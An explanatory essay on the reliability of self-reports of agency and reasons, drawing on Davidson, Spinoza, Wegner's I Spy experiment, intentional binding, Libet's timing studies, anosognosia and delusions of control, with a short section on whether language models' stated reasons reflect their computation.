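# How far self-reports of reasons and agency can be trusted as evidence of behaviour

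## What does a report of agency or of a reason claim?

A self-report is a subject's own statement about its states, reasons, control or likely behaviour. Courts take such statements from defendants, doctors take them from patients, and much of psychology depends on them. Some self-reports concern the origin of an action. People give a report of agency when they say that they did something and were in control of it, and a report of a reason when they say why they did it. Researchers now put the same questions to AI systems, which also answer fluently in the first person. Experiments can partly establish how often such reports match whatever produced the behaviour, but an experimenter first needs to know what the report claims.

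### Authorship, control and reason

Suppose that Maria shuts the window during a meeting. When a colleague asks about it, she says, "I shut it because of the traffic, but I could have left it open." She is making three claims: that she shut the window (authorship), that she could have left it open (control), and that the traffic was why she shut it (her reason). People treat the three as one because in ordinary life they are mostly true together, but one can be true while another is false.

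Maria might have a compulsion to shut windows that no effort could have overcome that day, and the traffic might have had nothing to do with it. She would then be right that she shut the window, but wrong that she could have left it open and that the traffic was her reason. Or a gust might slam the window just as her hand reaches the frame, and she might think she shut it herself. She could have kept it open, because she had time to catch the frame, but she did not shut it, and her dislike of noise does not explain why it shut.

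It is harder to construct a case in which the reason is true but the person did not author the act, since "I did it because" contains "I did it". The causal part of the claim can still be true on its own. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who holds another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes the case as a problem for theories of action because the climber's want and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally.

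Even a plain claim to have done something depends on how the speaker describes the act. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. For Davidson this is one action under four descriptions, and the man acted intentionally under only some of them. Other philosophers treat alerting the prowler as a separate action that the intentional one generates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. On both views he alerted the prowler without meaning to, so "I did it" can be true when "I meant to do it" is false.

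Psychologists also distinguish being the author of an action from experiencing oneself as its author. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. People sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, and sometimes act without feeling responsible for the outcome. Within this experience, researchers often separate a feeling of agency, the low-level and unreflective part that accompanies movement, from a judgement of agency, the explicit verdict "I did that". The judgement also draws on beliefs and context. Maria might reach it just by noticing that she was the only person near the window, and anyone else in the room could conclude the same about her. A court that finds a defendant guilty likewise judges someone else's agency, and its judgement may contradict the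 defendant's own.

In most situations, the question "did you do that?" is strange, because nobody else could have done it. Experimenters who want to ask it therefore often build situations in which it is unclear who acted. The error rates they find there may not hold for ordinary actions, such as shutting an office window.

### Spinoza's stone

"I could have left it open" is a claim about something that did not happen, so nobody can settle it by watching the one occasion. Maria's certainty does not settle it either. The classic argument for this comes from a letter by the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza. He asks his reader to imagine a stone that keeps moving after an outside push has ended, and that can think and knows it is striving to keep moving. Aware only of its striving, the stone would believe that it was completely free and that it kept moving only because it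 wanted to. Spinoza thought the freedom people boast of was the same, because they are aware of their desires but ignorant of what caused them. His examples include an infant who wants milk, an angry child who wants revenge, and a drunk who talks freely and regrets it when sober.

Spinoza's example shows that a sincere conviction of freedom is compatible with being completely determined from outside, so the conviction alone is no evidence against such determination. But he stipulates that the stone is ignorant of what moves it. How far people are ignorant of what moves them is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of action to another.

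The stone also lacks the control that Maria has, because it would fly on whatever it wished, while she would presumably have stayed in her chair if she had wanted the window open. Actual control is the degree to which a subject's behaviour depends on their own intentions and would change if those intentions changed. A person can have plenty of it even if all her intentions have prior causes. Spinoza came close to this view when he granted that people are sometimes unconstrained, if constraint means acting against one's will, and denied only that they ever act without necessity.

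So Maria's claim is ambiguous. She may mean that she would have left the window open if she had wanted to, which an experimenter can test by changing what she wants. Or she may mean that she could have left it open even with her wants, her brain and everything else exactly as they were. No experiment can test that, because nobody can recreate those exact conditions. When a psychologist shows that somebody had or lacked control, the finding concerns only the first kind of claim.

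### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, for which someone acts. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then cites child obesity, she gives a true and good reason for the tax, but not the reason she acted.

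A speaker can be sincere and still name the wrong reason. The standard argument for this comes from Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, which reprints his 1963 essay. He analyses a reason for acting as a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, paired with a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise will do it, and exercises. He might still be exercising for some other reason, perhaps to see a friend at the gym. Davidson asked what more is needed for it to be true that the man exercised because he wanted to lose weight. He answered that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

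A stated reason therefore has to fit the action, meaning that someone with that attitude and that belief would see a point in acting that way, and it has to have produced the action. A listener who finds Maria's explanation sensible has checked only the fit. In Davidson's example, someone who poisons Charles may want to spare him pain and may also want him out of the way. Both motives fit the act, but the poisoner may be wrong about which one produced it. Davidson thought such mistakes especially likely when one motive is pleasing and the other is not.

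A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was responding to, rejected the causal answer. He held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a setting. A driver nears a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and raises his arm; the setting lets us see the raised arm as a signal. Davidson replied that the driver could have had that reason and raised his arm without raising it for that reason. As Speaks points out, Davidson's case for causation rests mainly on the lack of a good alternative account of the word "because". The causal answer is also incomplete. The climber's want and belief did cause his grip to loosen, but not in the right way, and philosophers still argue about what the right way is. Non-causal theories keep some defenders, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency describes them as widely rejected. A defender who admits that people sometimes act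 on only one of two available reasons still has to explain what makes that reason the one they acted on.

If someone acted for only one reason, we can check their report of it by removing that reason and seeing whether the action disappears. This test can fail when there were several reasons. Suppose the noise and the cold both bothered Maria, and either would have been enough to make her shut the window. Without the noise she would still have shut it, even though the noise may well have moved her. Davidson observed that what emerges afterwards as *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time. A report that names a single reason can therefore mislead by omitting the others, even when the named reason contributed to the action.

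### What the speaker is in a position to know

Introspection is learning about one's own states through a process that depends on those states, and not only on evidence available to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), it must at a minimum concern what is happening in one's own mind now or was happening a moment ago. Maria's "the noise was bothering me", if she says it at the time, is plausibly introspective. "That is why I shut the window" adds a causal claim, and it is much less clear that introspection can reveal causes at all. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, probably the best-known sceptics about self-knowledge, denied that people have access to the processes behind their behaviour, but accepted that people can be nearly certain about their present attitudes and sensations. A report of a reason combines an attitude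 with a causal claim, and the speaker's justified confidence about the attitude can easily spread to the cause.

Davidson held that people usually know their reasons without evidence or observation, though he admitted that they can be wrong. Speaks objects that this leaves the main question unanswered, which is how anyone could know a causal relation in that way.

The speaker's advantage is usually called privileged access, meaning access to information about oneself that an equally informed outsider could not obtain as reliably or as easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection compares this to looking into a kaleidoscope. The person looking into the tube is the natural one to ask about the colours, but that person may be colour-blind, and an engineer could build a detector that reads the pattern better from outside. A report can be correct without showing privileged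 access, which requires doing better than others. If strangers who hear only about the meeting, the window and the traffic guess the same reason that Maria gives, they have learned nothing from her report that they could not work out for themselves.

A false report may be a lie, a confabulation or an honest error. The corrupt minister who cites child obesity is lying, because she believes something else and means to mislead. Confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded account of one's own behaviour, given without intent to deceive. If a compulsion moved Maria and she mentions the traffic because traffic is the sort of thing that makes people shut windows, she is confabulating. She would still be confabulating if the traffic happened to have played a part, because her grounds for saying so would be just as poor. In an honest error, the speaker has decent grounds but the claim is false, as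 when a would-be poisoner says "I am poisoning Charles" and has picked up the poisoned cup by mistake. A promise of anonymity may reduce lying but does not reduce confabulation. The words alone seldom show which of the three has occurred. Researchers who study racial prejudice, for example, have trouble separating people who hide a bias from people who are unaware of one, because both groups deny having it.

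### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word in a text. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network by adjusting the numbers so that it predicts a huge body of mostly human writing, much of which consists of people explaining themselves. They then adjust the numbers further to favour answers they prefer, which can include answers about what the system is and why it replied as it did. A model can therefore produce a fluent "I chose this because..." whether or not the sentence matches anything in the computation. Learning to talk this way from people does not make the sentence false, since children also learn from other people how to talk about reasons.

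Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the numbers learned in training stay fixed. A chain of thought is output text, in the form of reasoning, that the model writes before its answer. The network computes later words partly from this text, so the written reasoning can shape the answer, but it can also accompany an answer already determined by something else in the input. The words "lie" and "confabulate" fit these systems awkwardly, since both depend on what the speaker believes and intends. A researcher can measure a mismatch between a stated reason and what actually influenced the answer without deciding whether the model believes anything.

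### Ground truth

To call a report wrong, researchers need some independent knowledge of what produced the behaviour. They get it in four main ways, all of which have gaps.

An experimenter can secretly manipulate the cause. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, some participants expected to meet a job applicant and others did not. The expectation changed how flexible they judged the applicant to be, but they denied that it had. This method is useful because the experimenter introduced the cause and so knows it was present. However, the expectation moved the ratings on average between groups, so any single participant who said "it made no difference to me" may have been right. The reason a participant gave may also have influenced the rating, since the planted cause need not be the only one. With a language model, a researcher can run the same text many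 times with and without the planted cause, which makes the individual case much easier to judge.

Alternatively, a researcher can fit a statistical model to many choices. Someone chooses repeatedly between pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. A common model puts the probability of choosing flat A over flat B at

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ))),

where aₖ and bₖ are the values of feature k in the two flats and wₖ is the weight that the feature carries. The researcher estimates the weights from the choices and compares them with the weights that the person claims to give. If the cheap flats in the set are always the small ones, the data cannot separate rent from size. The person may also follow a quite different procedure, such as rejecting anything above a fixed rent, which a weighted sum happens to imitate. And weights estimated over a hundred choices reveal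 little about why she took one particular flat.

Later behaviour offers an easier check. If Maria says that noise bothers her and that she can leave windows open when she likes, a colleague can watch what she does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that crediting something with mental states is appropriate when doing so yields successful predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, most defenders of the causal theory also require the right internal states, which predictions cannot fully test. Maria may predict her behaviour well because she has watched herself for years, as a close friend might have done, and she may predict it badly because her mind or her circumstances changed. Making the prediction aloud can also change what she does. Davidson argued that generalisations linking reasons to actions cannot be sharpened into laws that predict accurately,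 because a serious prediction would have to weigh all the agent's competing desires and beliefs. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason was false.

Finally, a researcher can record the mechanism itself, in brain activity or in a model's activations. Someone still has to interpret the recording, even though this looks like the most direct check. Davidson imagines a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another paper on Wednesday. The hurricane caused the catastrophe, but nobody would look for a law about page numbers. The laws behind an action may likewise use neurological or physical terms that do not correspond to "she wanted quiet". In one brain-imaging experiment, White participants showed more activity in the amygdala, a region that researchers associate with negative emotion, when they looked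 at Black faces than when they looked at White ones. The experimenters read this as a sign of a negative attitude towards Black people. That reading depends on a general association between a brain region and a kind of feeling, and philosophers do not yet generally accept that any measure of attitudes overrides what people report about their own. Researchers with access to a language model's internals can record every activation, change activations and see what happens to the answer. They still have to work out which activations, if any, amount to the reason that the model gave.

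## What produces the feeling of being in control?

When Maria shuts the window, she feels that the movement is hers without having to work it out. Some psychologists trace this feeling to the brain's system for controlling movement, which predicts what each movement will feel like. Others think that people infer it from the relation between their thoughts and what happens next, as someone watching billiards infers that one ball moved another. The difference affects how far we should trust a report of control, because signals that help to drive the muscles are closely tied to what the person actually does, whereas an inference can go wrong whenever its clues are misleading.

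### Predicting one's own movements

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes the leading version of the first explanation, the comparator model. Maria's goal is to have her hand on the window frame. Her brain turns the goal into a motor command, a set of signals to the muscles. Her arm moves, and her eyes, skin and joints send back information about where it is. The brain compares this with the goal and issues a new command if the hand is off course. But the information takes time to arrive, so a system that relied on it alone would correct mistakes too late. The brain therefore also uses a copy of the command, the efference copy, to predict where the arm will go and how the movement will feel.

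The brain can correct a bad command before the arm moves off course by comparing the predicted movement with the goal. The feeling of agency depends on another comparison, between the predicted sensation and the actual one. When the two match, Maria feels that she moved her arm. If a colleague knocks her elbow, the sensation differs from the prediction and she feels that something else moved it.

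People feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, as we would expect if the brain predicted the touch and discounted it. This would explain why people cannot tickle themselves. When experimenters show participants a video of their own hidden hand and delay or distort the movement enough, participants also report that the movement in the video does not match their own.

One difficulty for the comparator model is that a perfect match between predicted and actual sensations leaves a difference of zero, and it is unclear how that could produce a positive feeling. Veillette (2025), in *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness*, adds that a person must learn which sensations her actions cause before she can predict them, and to learn this she must already be able to pick those sensations out. Experimenters have also found cases in which the brain's damped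 response to a sensation and the participant's sense of agency did not occur together. Defenders of the model can posit a second, higher-level comparator to explain these cases, but then it is hard to say what result would count against the model.

Veillette's experiment nevertheless links the feeling of being in control to movement control. Electrical stimulation moved participants' muscles just before they could make the movement themselves, and the experimenters adjusted its timing until participants said they had caused some of the movements. The brain's early response to the stimulation predicted which movements they would claim. Participants were wrong about what had moved the muscle, but they were right about what they intended, since they had been about to make the same movement.

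### From feeling to judgement

Matthis Synofzik and colleagues proposed a two-step account of agency in 2008. First, the comparison of predicted and actual sensation contributes to a feeling of agency, which is so faint that people hardly notice it while all goes well. Then they form a judgement of agency, which can overrule the feeling. Suppose Maria is alone in the office and pushes the window gently, and it slams. She did not predict a slam, so the comparison should count against her having caused it, but she will probably still say that she did, because nobody else was there. Wolpe and Rowe (2014) point out in *Beyond the "urge to move"* that the judgement may in turn alter the feeling. An experimenter who asks "did you do that?" is therefore collecting the judgement, and may change the feeling by asking.

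Moore and his colleagues went on to propose that the sense of agency draws on many cues at once, and that the more reliable a cue is, the more it counts. Statisticians have a standard rule for combining estimates in this way. The weight of cue i is

wᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/sⱼ²),

where sᵢ is the spread of that cue's errors, measured as a standard deviation.

Suppose a participant points at a target with her hand under a screen, and a dot on the screen shows the movement rotated by an angle that she has to estimate. The feel of her arm (the motor cue) gives an estimate of 5 degrees with a spread of 10, and a hint from the experimenter (the contextual cue) gives 30 degrees with a spread of 20. Each cue is weighted in proportion to the inverse square of its spread, which is 0.01 for the motor cue and 0.0025 for the contextual cue, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Her combined estimate is 0.8 × 5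 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 degrees, and she might well accept the movement as hers. If her arm were numb and the motor spread rose to 40, the weights would swap and her estimate would become 25 degrees. She might then deny that the movement was hers, even though her arm and the dot had moved exactly as before.

These weights give the smallest average squared error if the cues err independently and neither is biased. An experimenter whose hints always point the wrong way can still mislead her. The question "Was that me?" also requires a yes-or-no answer, so the theory has to add a threshold at which a mismatch becomes too large to accept. Moore considers the theory promising but says it needs more thorough testing.

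### Inferring agency from one's thoughts

Daniel Wegner, a social psychologist, played down the role of the motor system. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it moves. You look away, look back, think the same thing, and it moves again. You would probably begin to feel that you were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley argue that we are in much the same position with our own arms and legs, since we think about what they will do and then see them do it.

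According to Wegner and Wheatley's theory, people feel that they willed an action when a thought about it comes just before the action (priority), fits the action (consistency), and is the only apparent cause (exclusivity). A woman who once thought of pouring soup over her boss, forgot about it, and does it days later should feel little sense of having willed it. Someone who thinks of a tree branch moving just before it moves would not feel that they had moved it if they noticed a lumberjack shaking the tree. The conditions also help to explain why people keep pressing pedestrian-crossing buttons that are not connected to the lights, since they press the button expecting the lights to change and the lights eventually change.

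Wegner and a colleague tested exclusivity by asking students to answer easy yes-or-no questions on behalf of another person, whose fingers rested on top of theirs. They told the students to sense that person's tiny muscle movements. The other person was working with the experimenters and heard no questions. The students answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly, so the knowledge must have been their own, but they credited the other person, who seemed a plausible cause, with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers.

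Wegner and Wheatley also make a stronger claim, that the feeling of will is an illusion. Unconscious processes might produce both the thought and the action, just as hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and drownings, so that the thought previews the action without causing it. This does not follow from their theory about the feeling, since an inferred cause may be a real one. There is also evidence that conscious plans change behaviour. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* describes a study by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer of women who had committed themselves to a breast self-examination within a month. All of those asked to decide when and where they would do it, and to write this down, did the examination, compared with 53 per cent of the others. The study leaves open whether a woman's feeling of will at the moment of acting reflects this effect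 of planning.

### The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley's best-known test was modelled on the Ouija board. Each of 51 students sat opposite someone who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from a children's book, *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds they heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

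The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the accomplice secretly received instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as the swan. The student heard that toy's name 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the remaining trials the accomplice let the student choose where to stop.

Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. The curved pattern across the four intervals was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p < .05). The experimenters also checked whether hearing a word drew students towards the toy it named. On the free trials, the cursor stopped an average of 7.60 cm from a toy when students had just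 heard it named and 7.83 cm from it when the word named something not in the picture. Chance could easily produce this difference.

The accomplice often failed to force the right stop, and the experimenters dropped those trials, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave a usable rating at each interval. Only eight gave one at all four. The analysis assumed that the trials were missing at random, which is doubtful if some failed because the student was pulling the other way.

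The scale is more of a problem. Even when the students stopped the cursor freely, their ratings averaged only 56, barely past the middle. They may have hardly been able to tell the two kinds of stop apart, or they may have been describing a joint action. Their fingers were on the board throughout, and someone who helps to carry a table can correctly say that she meant to put it down. On the second reading, the words changed how much of a shared stop the students claimed for themselves, but nobody came to feel that a thought alone had moved the cursor.

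I Spy does not appear to have a published direct replication, but related experiments support the priority condition. In *Vicarious agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004), participants watched themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's hands appeared where the participants' own normally would. Participants felt more control over the hands if they heard instructions announcing each movement beforehand, but not if the instructions came afterwards. Moore et al. (2009) list further studies in which earlier thoughts increased people's sense of agency, including one with words flashed too briefly for people to notice. The evidence for such unnoticed words is mixed, because an experiment that adjusted their visibility for each participant found no significant effect.

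### Measuring the feeling without asking

Because explicit answers mix feeling with belief, researchers have looked for an indirect measure. The most popular is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras reported in 2002. Participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key when they chose, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, on other trials, when they heard the tone. After subtracting the errors participants made when the key press or tone occurred alone, the experimenters found that participants placed the key press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval seemed 61 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, participants placed the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later,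 so the interval seemed longer. *The psychology of volition* treats this link between an intention and its outcome as the basis of our experience of agency.

Besides removing the intention, however, a magnetic pulse adds a jolt and may weaken the impression that the finger caused the tone. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that binding also occurred when a machine pressed the key, and argued that people bind causes to effects whether or not intention is involved. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to show participants a hand pressing a button while their own hand stayed still. With the sights and timings matched, binding was as strong as when participants pressed the button themselves. Other studies do find a difference, and a meta-analysis found that binding occurs for actions people watch others perform, but is weaker than for their own. Binding therefore seems to reflect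 at least a perceived causal link, and intention may strengthen the effect.

Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, note that binding can also differ from people's explicit judgements of agency. They treat binding as an experience that often accompanies intentional action. Strong binding in somebody who denies having acted therefore does not show that the denial is false.

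Binding has been more useful for showing that prediction and hindsight both contribute to the feeling of control. Moore and Haggard varied how often a key press produced a tone. When a press usually produced one, the perceived time of the press shifted towards the expected tone even on trials where no tone came, which only prediction can explain. When the tone was less likely, the shift appeared only if the tone sounded, so the tone must have changed the experience of a press that was already over. This is what we would expect from cue integration, because participants relied more on the outcome when their predictions were less reliable.

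### When did you decide?

Haggard took his clock from Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment, the most famous in this field. Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a dot go round a clock face and to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. People then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. It began at least 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and the person finds out about a third of a second later.

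That conclusion assumes that the reported time is right and that the start of the build-up is a decision. Wolpe and Rowe recount that people using the clock placed even simpler events slightly too early, a movement by about 85 milliseconds and a tap on the skin by about 50 milliseconds. An urge is harder to time, and some people may not experience it as a separate event. In *Probing for Intentions*, a study of self-paced button presses, three of the 12 participants whose answers the researchers analysed said that the intention and the action seemed to happen at the same moment.

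William Banks and Eve Isham showed in 2009 that the reported time of a decision depends partly on what happens after it. Their participants pressed a button and heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later, which made the press seem later than it was. The longer the delay, the later the participants reported deciding. In a second experiment, they watched their hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds and reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than they did without the delay. The beep came too late to affect when the participants decided, so they must have been inferring that time largely from when the action seemed to happen.

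People who report when they felt an urge to move may not be inferring it from the movement alone. Wolpe and Rowe describe recordings of single neurons in the human medial frontal cortex whose activity predicted when people would report the urge. The report could therefore draw on an inner event. But activity that predicts a movement would also predict any report that people infer from the movement, so the recordings do not show which explanation is right.

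Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned the other half of the conclusion in 2012. They modelled the activity that leads to a spontaneous movement as a quantity x that changes in small steps:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back down, and cξ is random noise. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. The push alone brings x to I/k, just under the threshold, and x then wanders until a random upward drift carries it over. A researcher who averages many recordings aligned to the moment of movement will always find a rise beforehand, because she has selected the moments when x had just drifted upwards. The average looks like slow preparation for the movement, even though the person had decided nothing when the rise began.

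The model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential when its settings were chosen to match how long people waited before moving. The researchers also played a click at unpredictable moments and told people to press a button as soon as they heard it. When people responded fastest, the electrical signal had tended to drift in the direction of the readiness potential before the click. They could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, but a chance drift already near the threshold would have let them respond sooner.

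If this is right, the commitment to move comes late, when x crosses the threshold, and Libet's result gives no reason to think that the brain was committed to moving a third of a second before the person knew. Banks and Isham's finding holds either way. People may control when they move and still report unreliably when they decided to. Finger movements with nothing at stake are also weak evidence about decisions that people think over.

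### Why an inferred feeling can still be accurate

An inference is only as good as its clues, and in ordinary life the clues to agency are good. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 per cent of the movements your arm makes are your own doing. Suppose too that a fitting thought comes just beforehand, with no rival cause in sight, in 95 per cent of those movements and in 5 per cent of the others. When the clues are present, the probability that you made the movement is

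(0.99 × 0.95) / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05),

or about 99.9 per cent. Now suppose that an experimenter makes half of the movements and arranges for the clues to accompany 95 per cent of hers as well. The same clues are then worth nothing, and the probability falls to 50 per cent. The person reasons no worse in the laboratory than at home, but someone has broken the connection between the clues and the facts.

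Wegner and Wheatley accept that the apparent cause of an action is probably its real cause some of the time. They also accept that the feeling of will can indicate that the mind is causing an action, especially in people who interpret themselves well, and deny only that the feeling is conclusive evidence of this.

People also have better information than Wegner's three conditions provide, because they can vary what they do and watch what changes. In a task that Veillette and colleagues used, two dots move around a screen, and the participant has four seconds to work out which one their mouse is partly steering. The researchers considered the task very easy when the mouse determined a quarter of the dot's path, and they used such trials to check whether people were paying attention. Wiggling the mouse to see which dot responds is a small experiment, and someone else's movements will rarely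 produce the same result.

We should therefore expect most errors where the clues don't match actual control. Examples include buttons that do nothing and dice, which cab drivers in St. Louis threw harder when they needed a high number. The mismatch also occurs in some patients whose reports of control are wrong, and in typists who misjudge which errors are their own.

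## When do people misreport their own control?

People can mistakenly claim control they lacked or deny control they had. Comparing their reports with the control they actually had gives four possible cases.

| | The person claims control | The person denies control |
|---|---|---|
| Control present | Correct: Maria says that she shut the window, and she did | Error: someone guides another person's hand over a keyboard and believes that the other person wrote the message |
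| Control absent | Error: a patient says that she has just moved her paralysed arm | Correct: Maria says that her arm moved because a colleague knocked her elbow |

Actual control comes in degrees, so some conditions fall between the rows. The table also leaves out lying, because the people in both error cells appear to believe what they say.

### Claiming to move a paralysed arm

A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left side of the body (hemiplegia). Some patients do not acknowledge the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. When a doctor asks such a patient to lift her left arm, she may say she has lifted it even though it has not moved.

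Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, describe how uneven the unawareness can be. A patient may deny that her arm is paralysed but accept that her leg is. Some patients admit to the paralysis and then try to walk, while others deny it and stay in bed. The wording of the question also matters, since some patients who overrate their own ability to walk answer more accurately when asked how well the examiner would walk in their condition.

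Kenneth Heilman proposed that these patients no longer form an intention to move. The brain then predicts no movement, so the patient has no failed prediction to alert her when her arm stays still. Chris Frith and colleagues proposed instead that the patient does intend to move and that her brain predicts the movement as usual. The prediction makes her feel that she has moved, and she does not notice that her arm stayed still, perhaps because the stroke has cut off sensory feedback. Anna Berti and colleagues largely agree with Frith, but think that the stroke has damaged the brain's ability to compare prediction with sensation. Heilman's theory can explain why a patient overlooks her paralysis, but it does not easily explain why she would feel a movement she never made.

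Muscle recordings mostly suggest that the intention survives. One exception is a patient studied by Heilman's group, whose chest muscles stayed slack when he tried to squeeze with his weak hand, whereas comparison patients' muscles contracted on both sides. But he could still squeeze a little, and Berti's group questioned whether he had anosognosia. When Berti's group asked another patient to reach with a paralysed left arm, they recorded activity in the muscle that runs from the neck to the left shoulder, as expected if the patient was trying. When people move both hands at once, each movement affects the other. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, found that in patients with anosognosia the intended movement of the paralysed hand altered the path of the healthy one, also suggesting an intention to move.

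Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether this intention produces the false report. They studied eight patients with a paralysed left arm, four with anosognosia and four without. Each patient saw a lifelike rubber hand and took it for their own left hand. In each trial, the experimenters told the patient to move the hand, led them to expect that an experimenter would move it, or gave them no reason to expect movement. The patient then said whether the hand had moved.

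When the rubber hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to say they had moved it if they had intended to move it. They could see it was still when they had expected someone else to move it, so they were not just ignoring the left side of space or missing anything unexpected. The patients without anosognosia did not claim to have moved a still hand.

The evidence is weaker than the reported statistic (U = 16, P < 0.001) suggests. The test compares the ranks of the two groups' scores, so if each patient counted once, the most extreme result would be for all four patients with anosognosia to outscore the other four. There are 70 ways to split eight patients into two labelled groups of four, so chance would produce that result one time in 70, and P could not fall below about 0.014. The analysis probably treated repeated answers from the same patient as independent, but these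 are little evidence of how other patients would respond.

An intact intention also cannot be the whole explanation, because patients without anosognosia have one too. Jenkinson and two colleagues asked patients where their thumb would go if they grasped a handle with the paralysed hand, and compared the answers with how they grasped it with the healthy hand. The two matched about 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient had anosognosia. The groups seem to differ in whether they become aware that the movement failed, though patients with anosognosia sometimes do. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011), three of twelve patients acknowledged more of their paralysis after trying to act. This does not explain why other patients still believe they can walk after falling out of bed. Emotion or more general problems with reasoning may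 contribute.

### Disowning one's own movements

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls what they do, which psychiatrists call a delusion of control. Moore quotes a patient who recognised the fingers picking up a pen as their own but said that what the fingers did was "nothing to do with me".

Faulty prediction could make people feel controlled from outside. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (Leptourgos and Corlett, 2020) reviews experiments in which people with schizophrenia showed less of the usual damping of self-produced sensations. In one experiment, patients who hallucinated or felt controlled from outside showed no damping. If the brain fails to predict what a movement will feel like, the movement may seem to happen to the patient, who then looks for someone or something that caused it.

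In the laboratory, the same patients often claim movements that are not theirs, whereas on this explanation alone we would expect them to disown their own. In one experiment, patients and an experimenter wore gloves, and the patients watched a screen showing either their own hand or the experimenter's. When the experimenter made the same movement as the patient, patients mistook the experimenter's hand for their own more often than healthy people did, especially if they had delusions of control or hallucinations. In another experiment, 30 patients felt too much agency over events, even events that happened before they acted.

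Both errors could come from unreliable predictions. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues asked 20 patients to point and then to judge where they had pointed. Without visual feedback, the patients' judgements varied more than healthy people's, and those whose judgements varied most tended to have stronger delusions of control. With false visual feedback, the patients shifted their judgements further towards it than healthy people did, as the theory of cue integration predicts. A patient may therefore claim a stranger's movement because it looks right, and disown her own when no external cue identifies it as hers. Wolpe and Rowe offer another explanation for the excessive claims. People with schizophrenia tend to draw conclusions from little evidence, so they may differ from healthy people in how they judge rather than in what they feel.

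The patients are mostly wrong to deny control, because they keep a good deal of it. In an experiment with 27 patients, those with symptoms were poor at noticing when the feedback did not match their movements, but they still corrected their hand movements for the mismatch. But in two older experiments, patients corrected fewer errors without visual cues, so their control was not entirely normal.

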